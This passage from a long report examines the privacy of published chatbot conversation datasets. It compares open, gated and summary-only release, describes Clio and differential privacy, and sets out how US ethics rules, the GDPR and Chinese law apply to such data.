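| Storage | Until deletion, then up to 30 days, or longer if already de-identified and separated from the account | Up to five years in de-identified form if the user allows training | 18 months by default, but up to three years for chats that people have reviewed |
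| If the user deletes a chat | No removal from trained models promised | Left out of future training, but stays in existing models and runs in progress | Reviewed chats stay |
| If the user sends feedback | The whole conversation may go into training, even after an opt-out | Kept for five years | Up to 24 hours of chats go with it, even with the setting off |

Someone who has carefully opted out of training may unintentionally hand over a conversation about an illness by pressing the thumbs-down button because the chatbot gave bad advice.

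People may also read the conversations. Cox reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (September 2026) that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes whole conversations, and rate the replies. Part of the aim was to make ChatGPT less sycophantic, which could help vulnerable users. The contractors did not see usernames. OpenAI tried to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive details could get through.

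Constantin (2026), in *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*, adds that reviewers could see a summary of what ChatGPT had stored about the user, which sometimes indicated where the person lived or what they had used the chatbot for before. This recreates the problem of linked conversations, because a reviewer might learn the pharmacist's town from the summary and her treatment from the letter.

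A June 2026 version of OpenAI's help page already mentioned sending portions of content to service providers for "data annotation", but few users are likely to understand from this phrase that a stranger may read their chat. Google is clearer, warning Gemini users not to enter anything confidential that they wouldn't want a reviewer to see. Anthropic also uses human reviewers for the chats of users who have turned on its training setting.

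A contractor bound by confidentiality is a much smaller audience than everyone who can download WildChat, but outsiders can still obtain conversations that a company stores privately. OpenAI says that The New York Times, which is suing it, demanded 20 million private ChatGPT conversations as possible evidence. OpenAI objected that the people who wrote them had no connection to the case. Deleting a chat before any such demand gives a user some protection, unless the company has already set aside a de-identified copy for training.

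## Open download, controlled access and publishing only summaries

A curator can let anyone download the conversations, give them only to approved researchers, or keep them private and publish a summary. The curator can easily relax restrictions later, but can't recall copies that people have already downloaded.

| | Open download | Click-through agreement | Controlled access | Summaries only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
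| Who can read the text | Anyone | Anyone who accepts the terms | Researchers whom the curator approves | Nobody outside the organisation that holds it |
| What readers promise | Usually to credit the source | Usually not to identify anyone | The same, plus to keep to a stated purpose | Nothing |
| Can the curator detect a breach? | No | Only if the results become public | Rarely, once the text is on someone else's computer | The curator can test summaries for leaks before release |
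| Can the curator recall a record? | Only from future versions | The curator can ask, but not check | The curator can demand deletion from a known list of people, but not check | The curator can delete the text, but published totals stay |
| Can others check the research? | Yes | Yes | Approved researchers can | Hardly |

### Licences and gates

Zheng and colleagues made LMSYS-Chat-1M publicly available, but anyone who downloads it must first agree not to identify people in it and not to redistribute it. The agreement places almost no burden on honest researchers, and it gives the curators grounds to object if someone publishes names. But the curators can't know what people do with the file after downloading it.

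Zhao and colleagues released WildChat under Ai2's ImpACT licences, which restrict some uses. Ai2 later moved it to a looser Open Data Commons licence, which lets anyone copy, adapt and redistribute the data if they credit the source. Developers can now mix WildChat into other datasets more easily, but the new licence does not forbid identifying people. The users had agreed that their conversations might be published, but nobody could ask them about the change of licence.

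The curators are stricter about toxic conversations, which they leave out of the main public version of the later release. To get the full set of 4,743,336 conversations, researchers must share contact details and explain why they need toxic data. According to the access page for *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, the curators will refuse vague reasons such as "for research purposes".

This gate restricts conversations according to how offensive they are, which is a poor guide to how much publishing them could harm the people who wrote them. In the first release, 88.5 per cent of the user messages that OpenAI's software flagged as toxic were sexual. An erotic story that reveals nothing about its author may therefore be restricted, while the pharmacist's letter, in which the software flagged nothing, is in the open file. Restricting conversations about health, debt or legal trouble would protect users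 better.

### Why recall fails

*sharetrawl*, a 2026 collection of 244,484 shared conversations from nine chatbot services, is one of the more serious attempts to make conversations withdrawable after release. Its maintainers approve access requests by hand. Researchers must promise not to identify anyone or redistribute the data, and to delete any conversation when notified that it has been removed. After a removal request, the maintainers drop the conversation from the next weekly version and erase the repository's history so that nobody can find it in an older version on the site.

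The removal procedure has several problems. To request a removal, people must post their share link on the dataset's discussion page, which draws attention to the conversation they want to hide. Many records also include the public post or file where the maintainers found the link, which could lead a reader to the author's account. About 31 per cent of the links came from ShareChat's list, so some people may also have to ask ShareChat's curators to remove theirs. The site counted 626 downloads in one month, and the maintainers cannot check whether any of those copies still contain a removed conversation.

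Derived datasets are even harder to trace. *Value Portrait* (Han, Choi and colleagues, 2025) draws on users' first messages from ShareGPT and LMSYS-Chat-1M, letters to an advice column and Reddit posts. From these, the researchers kept 104 queries that might reveal a model's values, favouring personal dilemmas over technical questions. They paired each query with five invented replies, showed each pair to about 46 survey participants and tested 44 language models on the results. They also put the dataset on GitHub. Deleting one of the original messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M would not remove it from the benchmark.

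Many datasets and models derive from WildChat. Zhao and colleagues themselves set aside 14,743 conversations for a separate benchmark, WildBench, and ShareLM includes WildChat-1M. *Olmo-WildChat*, by the Hugging Face user xiaoqingsun004, is a model trained on 10,000 of the conversations. Hugging Face's terms may also prevent uploaders from withdrawing permission to reuse their data. According to ConductAtlas' *User Content License to Hugging Face*, a third-party summary, anyone who uploads material publicly gives every other user an irrevocable licence to copy and adapt it.

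To remove the pharmacist's letter completely, someone would have to find all these copies and derived datasets and persuade each owner to delete it. Curators could make this easier by requiring anyone who builds on their dataset to keep the original record identifiers and register the new dataset with the curators. This would help trace datasets made by cooperative researchers, but not anonymous copies.

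### Donated histories

Data donation has an ethical advantage from the start because participants know they are giving their conversations to a study. For *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), Roy Chowdhury and Garimella recruited 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan through Clickworker, a site for paid online tasks. The participants exported their complete ChatGPT histories, a total of 202,590 conversations. Each received a fixed payment of at least the local minimum wage for the expected duration of the task.

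Before uploading their chat histories, participants consented to their use in research, on the understanding that they could withdraw and that the researchers would never publish the raw conversations. A script in each participant's browser removed names, email addresses and other direct identifiers so that they would not reach the researchers' computers. The researchers acknowledge that no script can reliably remove details about life events, workplaces or other people. They also sent text to AI companies for classification, under terms that forbid the companies from training on it.

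Roy Chowdhury and Garimella considered a public release like WildChat's and decided against it. They argue that a WildChat record is a single session from an anonymous user, whereas their records are personal histories covering several years, linked to age, gender and country. WildChat's hashed addresses weaken that contrast, but the decision is still sound. Researchers at academic institutions can instead apply to read part of the text for a stated purpose. They must sign an agreement that forbids re-identification, redistribution and commercial use, and their own institution reviews it.

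Everyone else gets labels for each conversation, such as its topic, purpose, language and month, together with the participant's age, gender and country. These labels are enough to recalculate the paper's quantitative results, but not to find out whether the labels are right. One of the main findings is that conversations in which users express themselves, rather than ask for information or delegate a task, rose to roughly a fifth or more in every country. When one of the researchers labelled 194 conversations by hand, only 35 per cent of those that the software had called expressive really were, and the software found 78 per cent of the true ones. If those rates held throughout, a reported share of 20 per cent would correspond to a true share of about 9 per cent:

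0.20 × 0.35 ÷ 0.78 ≈ 0.09

Roy Chowdhury and Garimella disclose the problem and treat their figure as an upper bound. If they had not done so, an outsider with only the labels would have calculated 20 per cent every time.

Labels can also expose people. The Pakistani sample included 50 women, and only 33 participants were over 35. If the file gives exact ages, an older woman may be the only person with her combination of age, gender and country. Anyone who knew she took part could then see in which months she asked about her health. Publishing age bands and merging small groups would largely prevent this.

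Garimella also worked on a smaller donation study with a less consistent plan for release. For *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026), Ammari, Chen and colleagues collected 10,536 messages from 36 students at an American university. The consent form explained that conversations could reveal confidential information and that participants could withdraw at any time. But the researchers kept no link between students and their histories, so they could not delete a student's history after it was donated. This protects the students if the research records leak, but it makes withdrawal almost meaningless.

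The form also told students that the researchers might share de-identified data "in aggregated form". But the researchers plan to release the de-identified dataset itself, after further checks. Its fields include a user number, session titles, times and the text. Most people would not call this data aggregated, because a reader could follow each student through an average of 45 sessions.

Ammari and colleagues also paid students $2 for each friend they referred, up to five friends. Some participants therefore know who else is probably among the 36, and they could recognise a friend from a story about a professor or a breakup. Controlled access, as in the larger study, would suit these histories much better.

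### How companies summarise conversations

Clio, Anthropic's system for studying its users, lets the company publish findings without publishing any conversations. Suppose the pharmacist had written her letter with Claude. A language model would first summarise her request without private details, perhaps as "shorten a letter asking for medical leave" (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024). Software would turn the summary into an embedding and group it with similar ones. Clio would discard the group if it contained too few accounts or conversations. Another model would write a title and description for each remaining group, and a further check would remove any description that contained private information.

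Tamkin and colleagues define private information broadly enough to include anything that could identify a village of 100 people or a business of 15, so a description that mentioned the pharmacy should be removed. In an audit of 5,000 conversations, they found no private information in the final groups. They also tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats, and it assigned 94 per cent of them to the right category. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, which a university could easily afford if it had the conversations.

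The minimum group size determines who is protected and which topics are left out of the published summaries. Anthropic tells users that each finding must represent "a meaningful diversity of users". *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) gives a group of fewer than 50 conversations as an example of one that Clio would drop. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio is therefore no use for finding a single case of extreme misuse, and that it can't prove that a behaviour never occurs.

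Anthropic does not apply the minimum sizes or the final check when it uses Clio to enforce its rules. Those results can be traced to individual accounts, and a small number of authorised staff may read flagged conversations. This is a reasonable way to catch spammers, but it means that some staff can see more than the published summaries show.

Outsiders must take a company's figures largely on trust. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) reports that users asked whom or what to vote for in about 0.01 per cent of American conversations with Claude, and that about 0.002 per cent of those conversations broke the company's election rules. In a sample of 250,000, those shares come to at most 25 and five conversations. If the software had missed another 20 violations, the true share of violations would be five times the reported one, and nobody outside Anthropic could tell.

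OpenAI's researchers, who also release only statistics, sort ChatGPT conversations by topic (24 in all) and by whether the user is asking, doing or expressing. Because OpenAI published its category definitions and classification prompt, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella could apply the same scheme to donated conversations. They then grouped the conversations without using OpenAI's categories and found uses that those broad categories didn't show, including Urdu–English translation in Pakistan and religious questions in Nigeria. Publishing the method lets outsiders test the categories, although they still can't test OpenAI's totals.

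Anthropic has gone further by letting three outside groups design their own studies using Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026), which describes the project, acknowledges that real usage data is concentrated in a handful of labs. *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) identifies the groups as METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and laboratories at Stanford and Oxford. Anthropic collected the data, the groups analysed it independently, and Anthropic released the aggregate results. The groups could therefore ask questions that Anthropic might not have asked, but Anthropic still chose the groups and ran the software.

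Summaries are not automatically safe either. Annamalai and colleagues attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65 per cent of the invented patient chats they targeted. The attack would be harder against the live service, so this figure is not an estimate of the risk to Claude's users. Anthropic acknowledged the general risk but questioned how practical the attack would be, and the auditors it hired for the pilot could not identify any users. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the audit did not consider the kind of attacker they had in mind, and that such an attacker becomes more likely as more outsiders get access. Their attack does show that a clean audit is reassuring only about the kinds of attacker the auditors considered.

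The researchers chose Clio because Anthropic had documented it well enough to test. Other companies' systems may be safer or much less safe. It would be a pity if companies concluded from this that publishing less is in their interest.

### Differential privacy

Clio relies on several imperfect filters. Differential privacy offers a mathematical guarantee instead: what the curator publishes must be almost equally likely whether or not any one record is in the data. For two collections D and D′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible results S:

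P(result in S, from D) ≤ e^ε × P(result in S, from D′)

A smaller ε (epsilon) gives more privacy. Including the pharmacist's letter can make any result at most 1.11 times as likely if ε is 0.1, and at most 2.72 times as likely if ε is 1. A reader therefore learns very little from the result about whether her letter was included. Curators achieve this by adding random noise to what they publish.

*Differentially Private Semantic Plans for Aggregate Insight Generation* (2026) applies differential privacy to summaries like Clio's. The method sorts records into ten groups, adds noise to each group's size, and publishes a group's description only if the noisy size is at least 50. With this noise, the description of a group of 60 records would almost always be published if ε for this step were 1, but would be left out about one time in six if ε were 0.1.

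The threshold removes more information than the noise does. The reported runs used an analysis size of 2,000 records, so a topic normally needs about 50 of them, or 2.5 per cent, to appear in the summary. The conversations flagged for self-harm in LMSYS-Chat-1M, for example, come to fewer than two in every 2,000, so a safety researcher would find nothing about them in such a summary. A sample of 100,000 would contain about 86, enough to pass the threshold if the software put most of them in one group. Companies with millions of conversations can therefore use this kind of privacy protection much more easily than a university with a few thousand donated ones.

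The guarantee also depends on what counts as a record. If each conversation is a separate record, the guarantee is weaker for people with many conversations. The median participant in Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's study had 60. With ε at 0.1 per conversation, including all 60 could change the probability of a published result by a factor of up to e^6, or about 400, which is too loose a limit to offer much protection. A curator should protect each person's whole history, even though this requires more noise.

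Noise damages text far more than it damages totals. In Pham and colleagues' test, it made the coding sessions unintelligible. Similarly, Tamkin and colleagues cite the difficulty of applying differential privacy to rich written descriptions as a reason for not using it in Clio.

### Synthetic conversations as a release

A curator could instead publish invented conversations that resemble the real ones. Anyone could read and share them, and there would be nobody to recall them for. The difficulty is making them resemble real use closely enough. Zhao and colleagues compared WildChat with Alpaca, an early dataset whose prompts a language model wrote:

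| | Alpaca | WildChat |
|---|---|---|
| Average length of a user's message | 20 tokens | 296 tokens |
| Average turns in a conversation | 1.0 | 2.5 |
| User messages flagged by OpenAI's software | 0.01% | 6.05% |

The comparison puts synthetic data at a disadvantage, because Alpaca was designed to provide short instructions, not to imitate chatbot users, and newer models would do better. But a dataset with almost no harmful messages, pasted documents or changes of subject would be useless for much of the research that WildChat supports. A curator can check for such gaps only by comparing the synthetic conversations with real ones, so somebody still has to keep the real ones.

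Synthetic conversations may also contain memorised phrases if the curator trains the generating model on real conversations. Training the model with differential privacy limits this, but the noise added during training makes rare kinds of conversation harder to imitate, and those are often the ones researchers want.

### Whom restriction protects and whom it excludes

The best reason to restrict access is that fewer people could then hurt the pharmacist. A researcher who has signed an agreement under their own name has a job and a reputation to lose, while someone who downloads WildChat may have neither. Restricting access matters more as identifying people gets cheaper, and an AI agent can now attempt it for a few dollars. Someone may still break the agreement without the curator ever finding out. To make detection more likely, the curator could plant a few different invented conversations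 in each approved copy, so that a leaked copy could be traced to the researcher who received it.

But access tends to go to those who already have the most. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella accept applications only from researchers at academic institutions, a rule that would exclude Roy Chowdhury, an independent researcher in Kolkata. Two of Anthropic's three partners were at Stanford and Oxford. A journalist in Lagos or a small charity that helps people harmed by chatbots would probably struggle to get access by either route, though they might ask better questions about how people in their communities use chatbots.

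The other drawback is that only the companies can see what their products do. A university that restricts its own dataset has no product to defend, but a chatbot company that restricts access decides who may look for findings that might embarrass it. Even Tamkin and colleagues had to use WildChat when they wanted to show readers real conversations alongside Clio's summaries of them.

These drawbacks are objections to how curators grant access more than to restriction itself. A curator could judge applicants by their plans and security rather than their employer, and publish how many it refuses and why. For the most sensitive chat histories, researchers could send code for the curator to run and receive only the results. This would let a stranger without a university post check a finding, though it would take staff time and cause some delay.

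Users' full chat histories should be under controlled access, because much of the danger comes from reading a person's conversations together. Open release is easier to defend for single conversations that users have reread and agreed to publish. These conversations would also be enough for much research on coding and everyday questions.

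## What ethics boards and data protection law require now

Ethics boards and data protection law can limit a curator's choice between open release and controlled access. An American university might need its ethics board's approval to publish the pharmacist's letter, and European data protection law might also apply because the pharmacist lives in Ireland. The two systems cover different organisations and define an identifiable record differently, so a release can satisfy one and breach the other.

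### Whom the American rules cover

About 20 US federal agencies share a policy on research with people, known as the Common Rule. According to the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), they include the National Science Foundation and the Defense Department. The rule covers research that these agencies conduct, fund or regulate, so it normally doesn't cover a company that studies its own users with its own money. Many universities apply similar standards to all their research, however it is funded.

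WildChat may have been covered, since Zhao and colleagues thank DARPA, the Defense Department's research agency, for supporting the project. Their paper doesn't mention an ethics board, but they didn't necessarily break any rule. A board may have decided that the project needed no approval, and the researchers may have left this out of the paper.

The Code of Federal Regulations' *Protection of Human Subjects* (2021) defines research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalizable knowledge. A company that reads chats only to fix its own product is probably not doing research by this definition, even if it reads the same messages a university would.

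For the rule to apply, the people in the data must also be human subjects, meaning living individuals about whom an investigator either obtains information through interaction or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information. The rule therefore does not cover a dead person's chat log, although living relatives mentioned in it may still count as human subjects.

The words "about whom" are hard to apply to AI research. When OpenAI replayed WildChat messages to see how new models misbehave, it wanted information about the models, not the users. HHS asked its advisory committee on research protections, SACHRP, whether work with AI meets this part of the definition. The committee felt it had to respond quickly, but its members could not agree even on a short background description of AI (SACHRP, 2022). It also noted broad concern that data used in AI research could harm groups as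 well as individuals, a problem that a rule built around individual subjects is poorly suited to address.

### Why a downloaded dataset usually needs no approval

HHS advises institutions to ask first whether a project is research, then whether it involves human subjects, and then whether it is exempt. The answers can differ between the curator who runs a chatbot and a researcher who later downloads the conversations.

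| Question | Curator who runs the chatbot | Researcher who downloads the redacted dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Does a federal agency fund or regulate the work? | Depends on the grant | Depends on the grant |
| Is it research? | Usually | Usually |
| Does the investigator interact with the users? | Arguably, through the service and consent screen | No |
| Does the investigator hold identifiable private information? | Probably, before redaction | Usually judged not to |
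| Does an exemption apply? | Possibly | Rarely needs an answer |

The rule still applies to a curator who redacts the conversations. HHS explains that an investigator who obtains information by interacting with people is studying human subjects, even if the investigator removes every identifier before analysing it. Someone who only supplies coded data to other researchers is not taking part in their research, but a supplier who also helps analyse the data or co-authors the paper is.

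For a researcher who downloads WildChat, the answer depends on the words "private" and "identifiable". Information is private if someone provided it for a specific purpose and could reasonably expect that it would not be made public. WildChat's users had agreed to publication, so a board could decide that the pharmacist's treatment was not private information, however sensitive it was. It would be harder to decide this about the miscarriage of Siobhan, the colleague the pharmacist mentioned, because she had not agreed to anything.

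Private information is identifiable if the investigator knows or "may readily" ascertain whose it is. A linguist in Ohio who has never heard of the harbour town probably could not readily identify the pharmacist. The pharmacist's manager could, but what he could learn from the published file does not count because he is not the investigator.

Under HHS guidance, data can include a code derived from identifying details, such as a hashed IP address, and still count as non-identifiable if the researchers cannot readily work out who the person is. American health privacy rules are stricter, and do not let a hospital treat a record as de-identified if it carries a code derived from information about the patient. The HHS guidance also gives examples in which someone keeps the key to the code and promises never to hand it over. That arrangement is impossible when a curator hashes addresses without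 a secret key, because there is no key to withhold.

What counts as "readily" also changes over time. AI agents like Li's can now quickly and cheaply look for the publications a scientist has described. A board that approved similar transcripts in 2019 could reasonably have called them unidentifiable, and might have to decide differently now. But Li's agent found convincing matches for only a few of the scientists, and the rule sets no percentage above which a whole dataset becomes identifiable. The usual answer still seems right for a file of single coding questions, but doubtful for a file in which one string links everything a person typed over two years.

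The Code of Federal Regulations requires the agencies to keep up with such changes by re-examining the meaning of "identifiable" at least every four years, with advice from experts in re-identification. They must also assess which techniques produce identifiable information and publish a list of them. The Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule* notes that privacy advocates have questioned the current definition. The World Privacy Forum describes a conference where HHS staff suggested that the department might need new criteria for judging the confidentiality of shared data.

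### The exemption for public information

Even if a board decides that the conversations are identifiable, it may find the project exempt. The most important exemption covers secondary research, which reuses information collected for another purpose. According to the University of Pittsburgh's *Exempt Criteria 45 CFR 46.104(d)(4)*, researchers may reuse identifiable private information without consent if it is publicly available, or if they record it so that nobody can readily identify the subjects and then neither contact nor re-identify them.

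The phrase "publicly available" is older than datasets of chatbot conversations, though an open download seems to fit its ordinary meaning. In *FAQs from Applicants*, written under an earlier version of the rule, the US National Institutes of Health explained that the phrase was meant for sources such as census data. Statisticians carefully protect census data before releasing it, whereas WildChat's curators relied on software that left some email addresses and working passwords in the text.

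The exemption can also, perversely, bring more oversight to a cautious release than to a riskier one. If a curator lets everyone download the conversations, later researchers can easily call them public and avoid full review. That argument is weaker when the curator releases them only to approved researchers, who may each have more paperwork as well.

HHS recommends that institutions name someone other than the researchers to decide these questions, because researchers have an interest in the answer. At UIW, a university in Texas, researchers must submit even exempt projects so that the board can confirm their status. UMBC's *Use of Publicly Available OR Identifiable Private Sources of Information* is less strict and lists approved archives whose data researchers can use. But UMBC asks them to contact the research office if merging public datasets might make people easier to identify. That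 advice would suit anyone who plans to match SWE-chat's named developers with anonymous coding conversations.

If a researcher unexpectedly learns partway through a project who wrote a conversation, HHS considers that the research now involves a human subject, and the board must review it unless an exemption applies. Deliberate re-identification raises the same issue from the start, because the definition of human-subjects research includes generating identifiable information. But only the second version of the secondary-research exemption forbids re-identification, so the version for publicly available information can in principle cover an attempt to name people in a public file. Wen and Li's board classed their search for the identities of Anthropic's interviewees as exempt, although that decision may rest on a different ground.

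When no exemption applies, the board can still waive informed consent. The Congressional Research Service (2026) lists three conditions: the research poses no more than minimal risk, the waiver does not harm the subjects' rights and welfare, and the research would not be practicable without the waiver. Minimal risk means roughly the risk of ordinary daily life or a routine examination. Counting how many people ask for help with sick-leave letters would probably qualify. Publishing the letters is harder to classify as minimal risk, because they could reveal details that few people put online in daily life, such as treatment for alcohol dependence.

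### What researchers report about review

Zhao and colleagues report that Ai2's legal team reviewed every WildChat release for compliance with data protection law and ethical standards. Yan and colleagues report that an ethics board approved the collection of ShareChat, and Stanford's ethics board declared SWE-chat exempt.

Legal review is useful, and it may catch problems that a university board would miss when a release reaches dozens of countries. But an institute's lawyers have to protect the institute, whereas an American ethics board must include someone from outside the institution and someone whose main interests are not scientific. These requirements don't guarantee a good decision, but they make it more likely that somebody will ask what the pharmacist would think of the release.

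Readers can also learn very little from a report of board approval. Yan and colleagues do not say whether their board considered the publication of the text as well as the collection of share links. They also do not say whether the board knew that some users had sent their links to a single friend.

A board might usefully have examined the researchers' own check on their redaction. A language model flagged about 63,500 of 1.3 million messages as possibly containing personal identifiers. The researchers read a sample of the flagged messages and judged only 3.7 per cent of the flags correct. If that rate held for all the flagged messages, roughly 2,300 still contained identifiers before the final filtering. The researchers describe the redaction as highly effective, but they read only flagged messages, so the check does not measure how many identifiers both the redaction software and the language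 model missed.

Some researchers decide that they need no ethics review, as Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues did for *Between Help and Harm*. Others acknowledge that they had none, as Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) did in *Criterion Validity of LLM-as-Judge for Business Outcomes in Conversational Commerce*. They studied whether sales conversations that scored well for quality also led to sales on a Chinese matchmaking platform, where parents look for partners for their adult children. For their main test, they drew 60 conversations between parents and human sales agents from a pool of 59,316.

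Users consented only by accepting the platform's user agreement. Chen and colleagues replaced names and removed phone numbers and locations, but conducted no formal ethics review. They concede that accepting blanket terms of service is not informed consent to research publication. They add that the parents were a vulnerable group, including elderly people who made impulsive purchases late at night, and recommend formal review for any later experiments.

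This is more candid than many ethics statements, but slightly confused. The researchers suggest that the work might have qualified for the American exemption for secondary research "with adequate de-identification", a phrase the exemption doesn't contain. The exemption's second version also forbids contacting or re-identifying the subjects. An American exemption would not determine what Chinese law requires of a Chinese platform.

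These papers are not a representative sample, so they cannot show how often researchers seek approval, receive an exemption or skip review. A proper count would also have to distinguish researchers who didn't seek review from those who did but didn't report it.

### The NeurIPS checklist

Conferences can require researchers to address ethics even when federal rules do not apply. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, makes authors complete a checklist. One question covers whether the paper describes the risks to participants, whether the researchers disclosed those risks, and whether an ethics board approved the work. Authors answer yes, no or not applicable, and give a short justification. *PICON* (Kim, Im and colleagues, 2026) includes its completed checklist.

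Kim and colleagues could easily answer yes because they had recruited 63 people for interviews, obtained their informed consent and a board's approval, and kept the responses private. A researcher who downloads a million WildChat conversations is more likely to choose "not applicable", which the instructions limit to papers involving neither crowdsourcing nor research with human subjects. The checklist therefore has the same gap as the Common Rule. Researchers who believe that downloaded conversations don't involve human subjects have nothing further to explain under that question.

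Another, more demanding question is about consent. Authors who release a new dataset should discuss whether and how they obtained consent from the people whose material it contains. This applies whether or not they consider their work human subjects research, so ShareChat's curators, for example, would have to explain that users had consented to sharing a link to their conversation, not to its inclusion in a dataset.

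Reviewers treat the checklist as one factor in judging a paper, and can refer a paper with possible ethical problems to separate ethics reviewers. Reviewers can do little to check an answer about board approval. Submissions are anonymous, so authors must leave out the name of the institution that reviewed the work. Procedures also vary between countries and institutions, according to the instructions. A false or careless "yes" would probably go unnoticed unless something else in the paper looked wrong.

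### When redacted text is still personal data

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers almost any organisation that handles personal data, whoever funds the project and whether or not it is research. Personal data means information relating to an identified or identifiable living person. A curator outside Europe is covered if it offers a service to people in the EU, even a free one, or monitors their behaviour there. Having a website that Europeans can reach is not enough on its own. Zhao and colleagues found that Germany and France together accounted for 7 per cent of WildChat's users by IP address, so whether the GDPR applies is a practical question for its curators.

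The GDPR's test for identifiability is broader than the American one. Recital 26, part of the explanatory text before the articles, covers all the means that the organisation or another person is reasonably likely to use to identify someone, given the cost, time and technology available. The pharmacist's manager may therefore count as another person, and an unchanged record can become personal data as AI agents get cheaper.

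The EU's Court of Justice refined this test in *EDPS v SRB*, decided on 4 September 2025. After the Spanish bank Banco Popular failed in 2017, the Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency for failing banks, invited former shareholders and creditors to comment on possible compensation. It replaced their names with codes, kept the information linking the codes to the names, and sent some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. Some commenters complained that nobody had told them about Deloitte, and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed.

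The court decided that a person's opinions relate to that person, so the comments were personal data for the SRB. It also held that coded data are not automatically personal data for everyone who receives them. If Deloitte could not reasonably identify the commenters, the comments might not have been personal data for Deloitte. But the SRB's duty to inform commenters about the recipients of their comments arose when it collected the comments, and depended on whether the SRB itself could identify the commenters. The case fell under a parallel regulation for EU institutions that uses the same definition of personal data.

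*EDPS v SRB* helps a distant researcher more than it helps the curator of a conversation dataset. The redacted letter may not be personal data for the linguist in Ohio, but the curator gives it to everyone, including people who know the pharmacist. The court repeated its earlier view that data can become personal when an organisation makes them available to someone with reasonable means of identifying the person. A curator who publishes openly should therefore assume that the GDPR still covers any conversation that an acquaintance could recognise. The ruling also gives curators a reason to tell users clearly, before they type anything, that strangers will be able to download the text.

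### Health, sexual life and people who never agreed

The GDPR gives extra protection to special categories of data, which include data about health, sexual life, religion and political opinions. An organisation may process such data only if one of a short list of exceptions applies. The EU's Court of Justice reads the categories broadly. In a 2022 case from Lithuania, it held that the published name of an official's partner could fall within them, because a reader could infer the official's sexual orientation from it.

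The pharmacist's letter is plainly about health. An erotic story is harder to classify because it may reveal nothing about the author's own life, and redaction software cannot distinguish the two kinds of text.

One exception is explicit consent. WildChat's pop-up asked directly about publication, which counts in the curators' favour. But consent must also be freely given, specific and informed, and users could not reach the chatbot without agreeing. Recital 33 allows people to consent to certain areas of research without knowing every future study, but an open licence that lets anyone use the data for any purpose is hard to describe as an area of research.

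Another exception covers data that someone has "manifestly made public". In a 2023 case about Meta, the court applied this to users who had deliberately chosen, with full knowledge of the facts, to make information accessible to an unlimited number of people. A programmer who posts a share link on Reddit probably meets that standard, but a user who sends a link to one friend does not. A ChatGPT user who ticked "Make this chat discoverable" without understanding it may not meet it either. This legal test draws a distinction close to the one that contextual integrity supports.

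Neither exception applies to Siobhan's miscarriage, because she neither consented nor published anything. The curator would need to rely on the exception for scientific research, which requires a basis in EU or national law and suitable safeguards. National laws differ, so a release may be lawful in one member state but not in another.

The GDPR is otherwise fairly permissive toward research. It treats research as compatible with the data's original purpose, and Recital 159 defines research to include technological development and privately funded work. But Article 89 requires safeguards such as collecting no more data than necessary, and researchers must use data that cannot identify anyone if that would serve their purpose. Recital 159 also calls for specific conditions on publication, so a university that studies the pharmacist's letter confidentially has a much stronger case than one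 that puts it online.

### Information, withdrawal and erasure

An organisation that collects data directly from people must tell them who it is, why it wants their data, who will receive the data and what rights they have. WildChat's notice covered part of this. An organisation that obtains data elsewhere, as ShareChat's curators did, must normally inform the people the data is about within a month. Researchers are exempt if informing people would be impossible or take disproportionate effort, but they must then protect people in other ways, such as by publishing the information.

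People must be able to withdraw consent as easily as they gave it. WildChat's users consented with two clicks, but the screen offered no way to withdraw, which is hard to reconcile with this rule. Withdrawal does not make earlier uses of the data unlawful, so researchers would not have to retract papers they had already written.

The pharmacist could also ask for erasure. Researchers may refuse if deletion would make their research impossible or seriously impair it, but deleting one conversation out of a million will rarely do so. If the curator has published the data, Article 17 also requires them to take reasonable steps to inform other organisations that hold copies. The curator can inform approved recipients, but not everyone who has downloaded an openly available dataset.

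Curators sometimes cannot tell which record belongs to the person making a request. The GDPR does not require them to collect extra details just to find out, but she regains these rights if she can supply something that identifies her record, such as the exact wording and time of her letter. This procedure is workable for datasets from services without accounts, although curators would need to guard against someone using it to confirm what a colleague had written.

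Under a December 2024 opinion of the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, models trained on the conversations cannot be assumed to be anonymous. A developer who claims that a model is anonymous must show that the chance of obtaining personal data from it is insignificant. The extraction experiments suggest that developers who fine-tune a model on a small conversation dataset should test this before making the claim.

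### Publication under Chinese law

China accounted for about 10 per cent of WildChat's users by IP address, according to Zhao and colleagues. Its Personal Information Protection Law, in force since 2021, can apply to foreign organisations that offer services to people in China or analyse their behaviour. The law requires separate consent to publish personal information, meaning consent to publication itself rather than to a long list of terms. WildChat's second pop-up comes quite close to this kind of consent. General terms of use like those for LMSYS-Chat-1M fit the requirement less well.

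Chinese law is stricter on researchers than the GDPR in one respect, because it has no general ground for handling personal information for scientific research. The law does not cover anonymised information, but information counts as anonymised only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. A redacted letter that a colleague would recognise may not count as anonymised.

### When a company sells its users' chats

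American companies can avoid both ethics boards and any law as broad as the GDPR. Suppose a company whose chatbot plays invented characters goes bankrupt and puts its users' chats up for sale. If users had treated the characters as friends or partners, the chats could contain as many sensitive disclosures as any research dataset.

No ethics board would have a role, because selling a company's assets is not research. State attorneys general could object, as many did when the genetic testing company 23andMe went bankrupt in 2025 and tried to sell its customers' data. Under American bankruptcy law, if a sale of personal information would breach the company's privacy policy, the court can approve it only after appointing an ombudsman to advise on users' privacy. A company whose policy already permits such transfers can avoid this step.

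Even if the sale excluded children's accounts, adults who had confided in a character would have to trust a new owner they had not chosen. If that owner kept the chats private, far fewer people would read them than can read WildChat.

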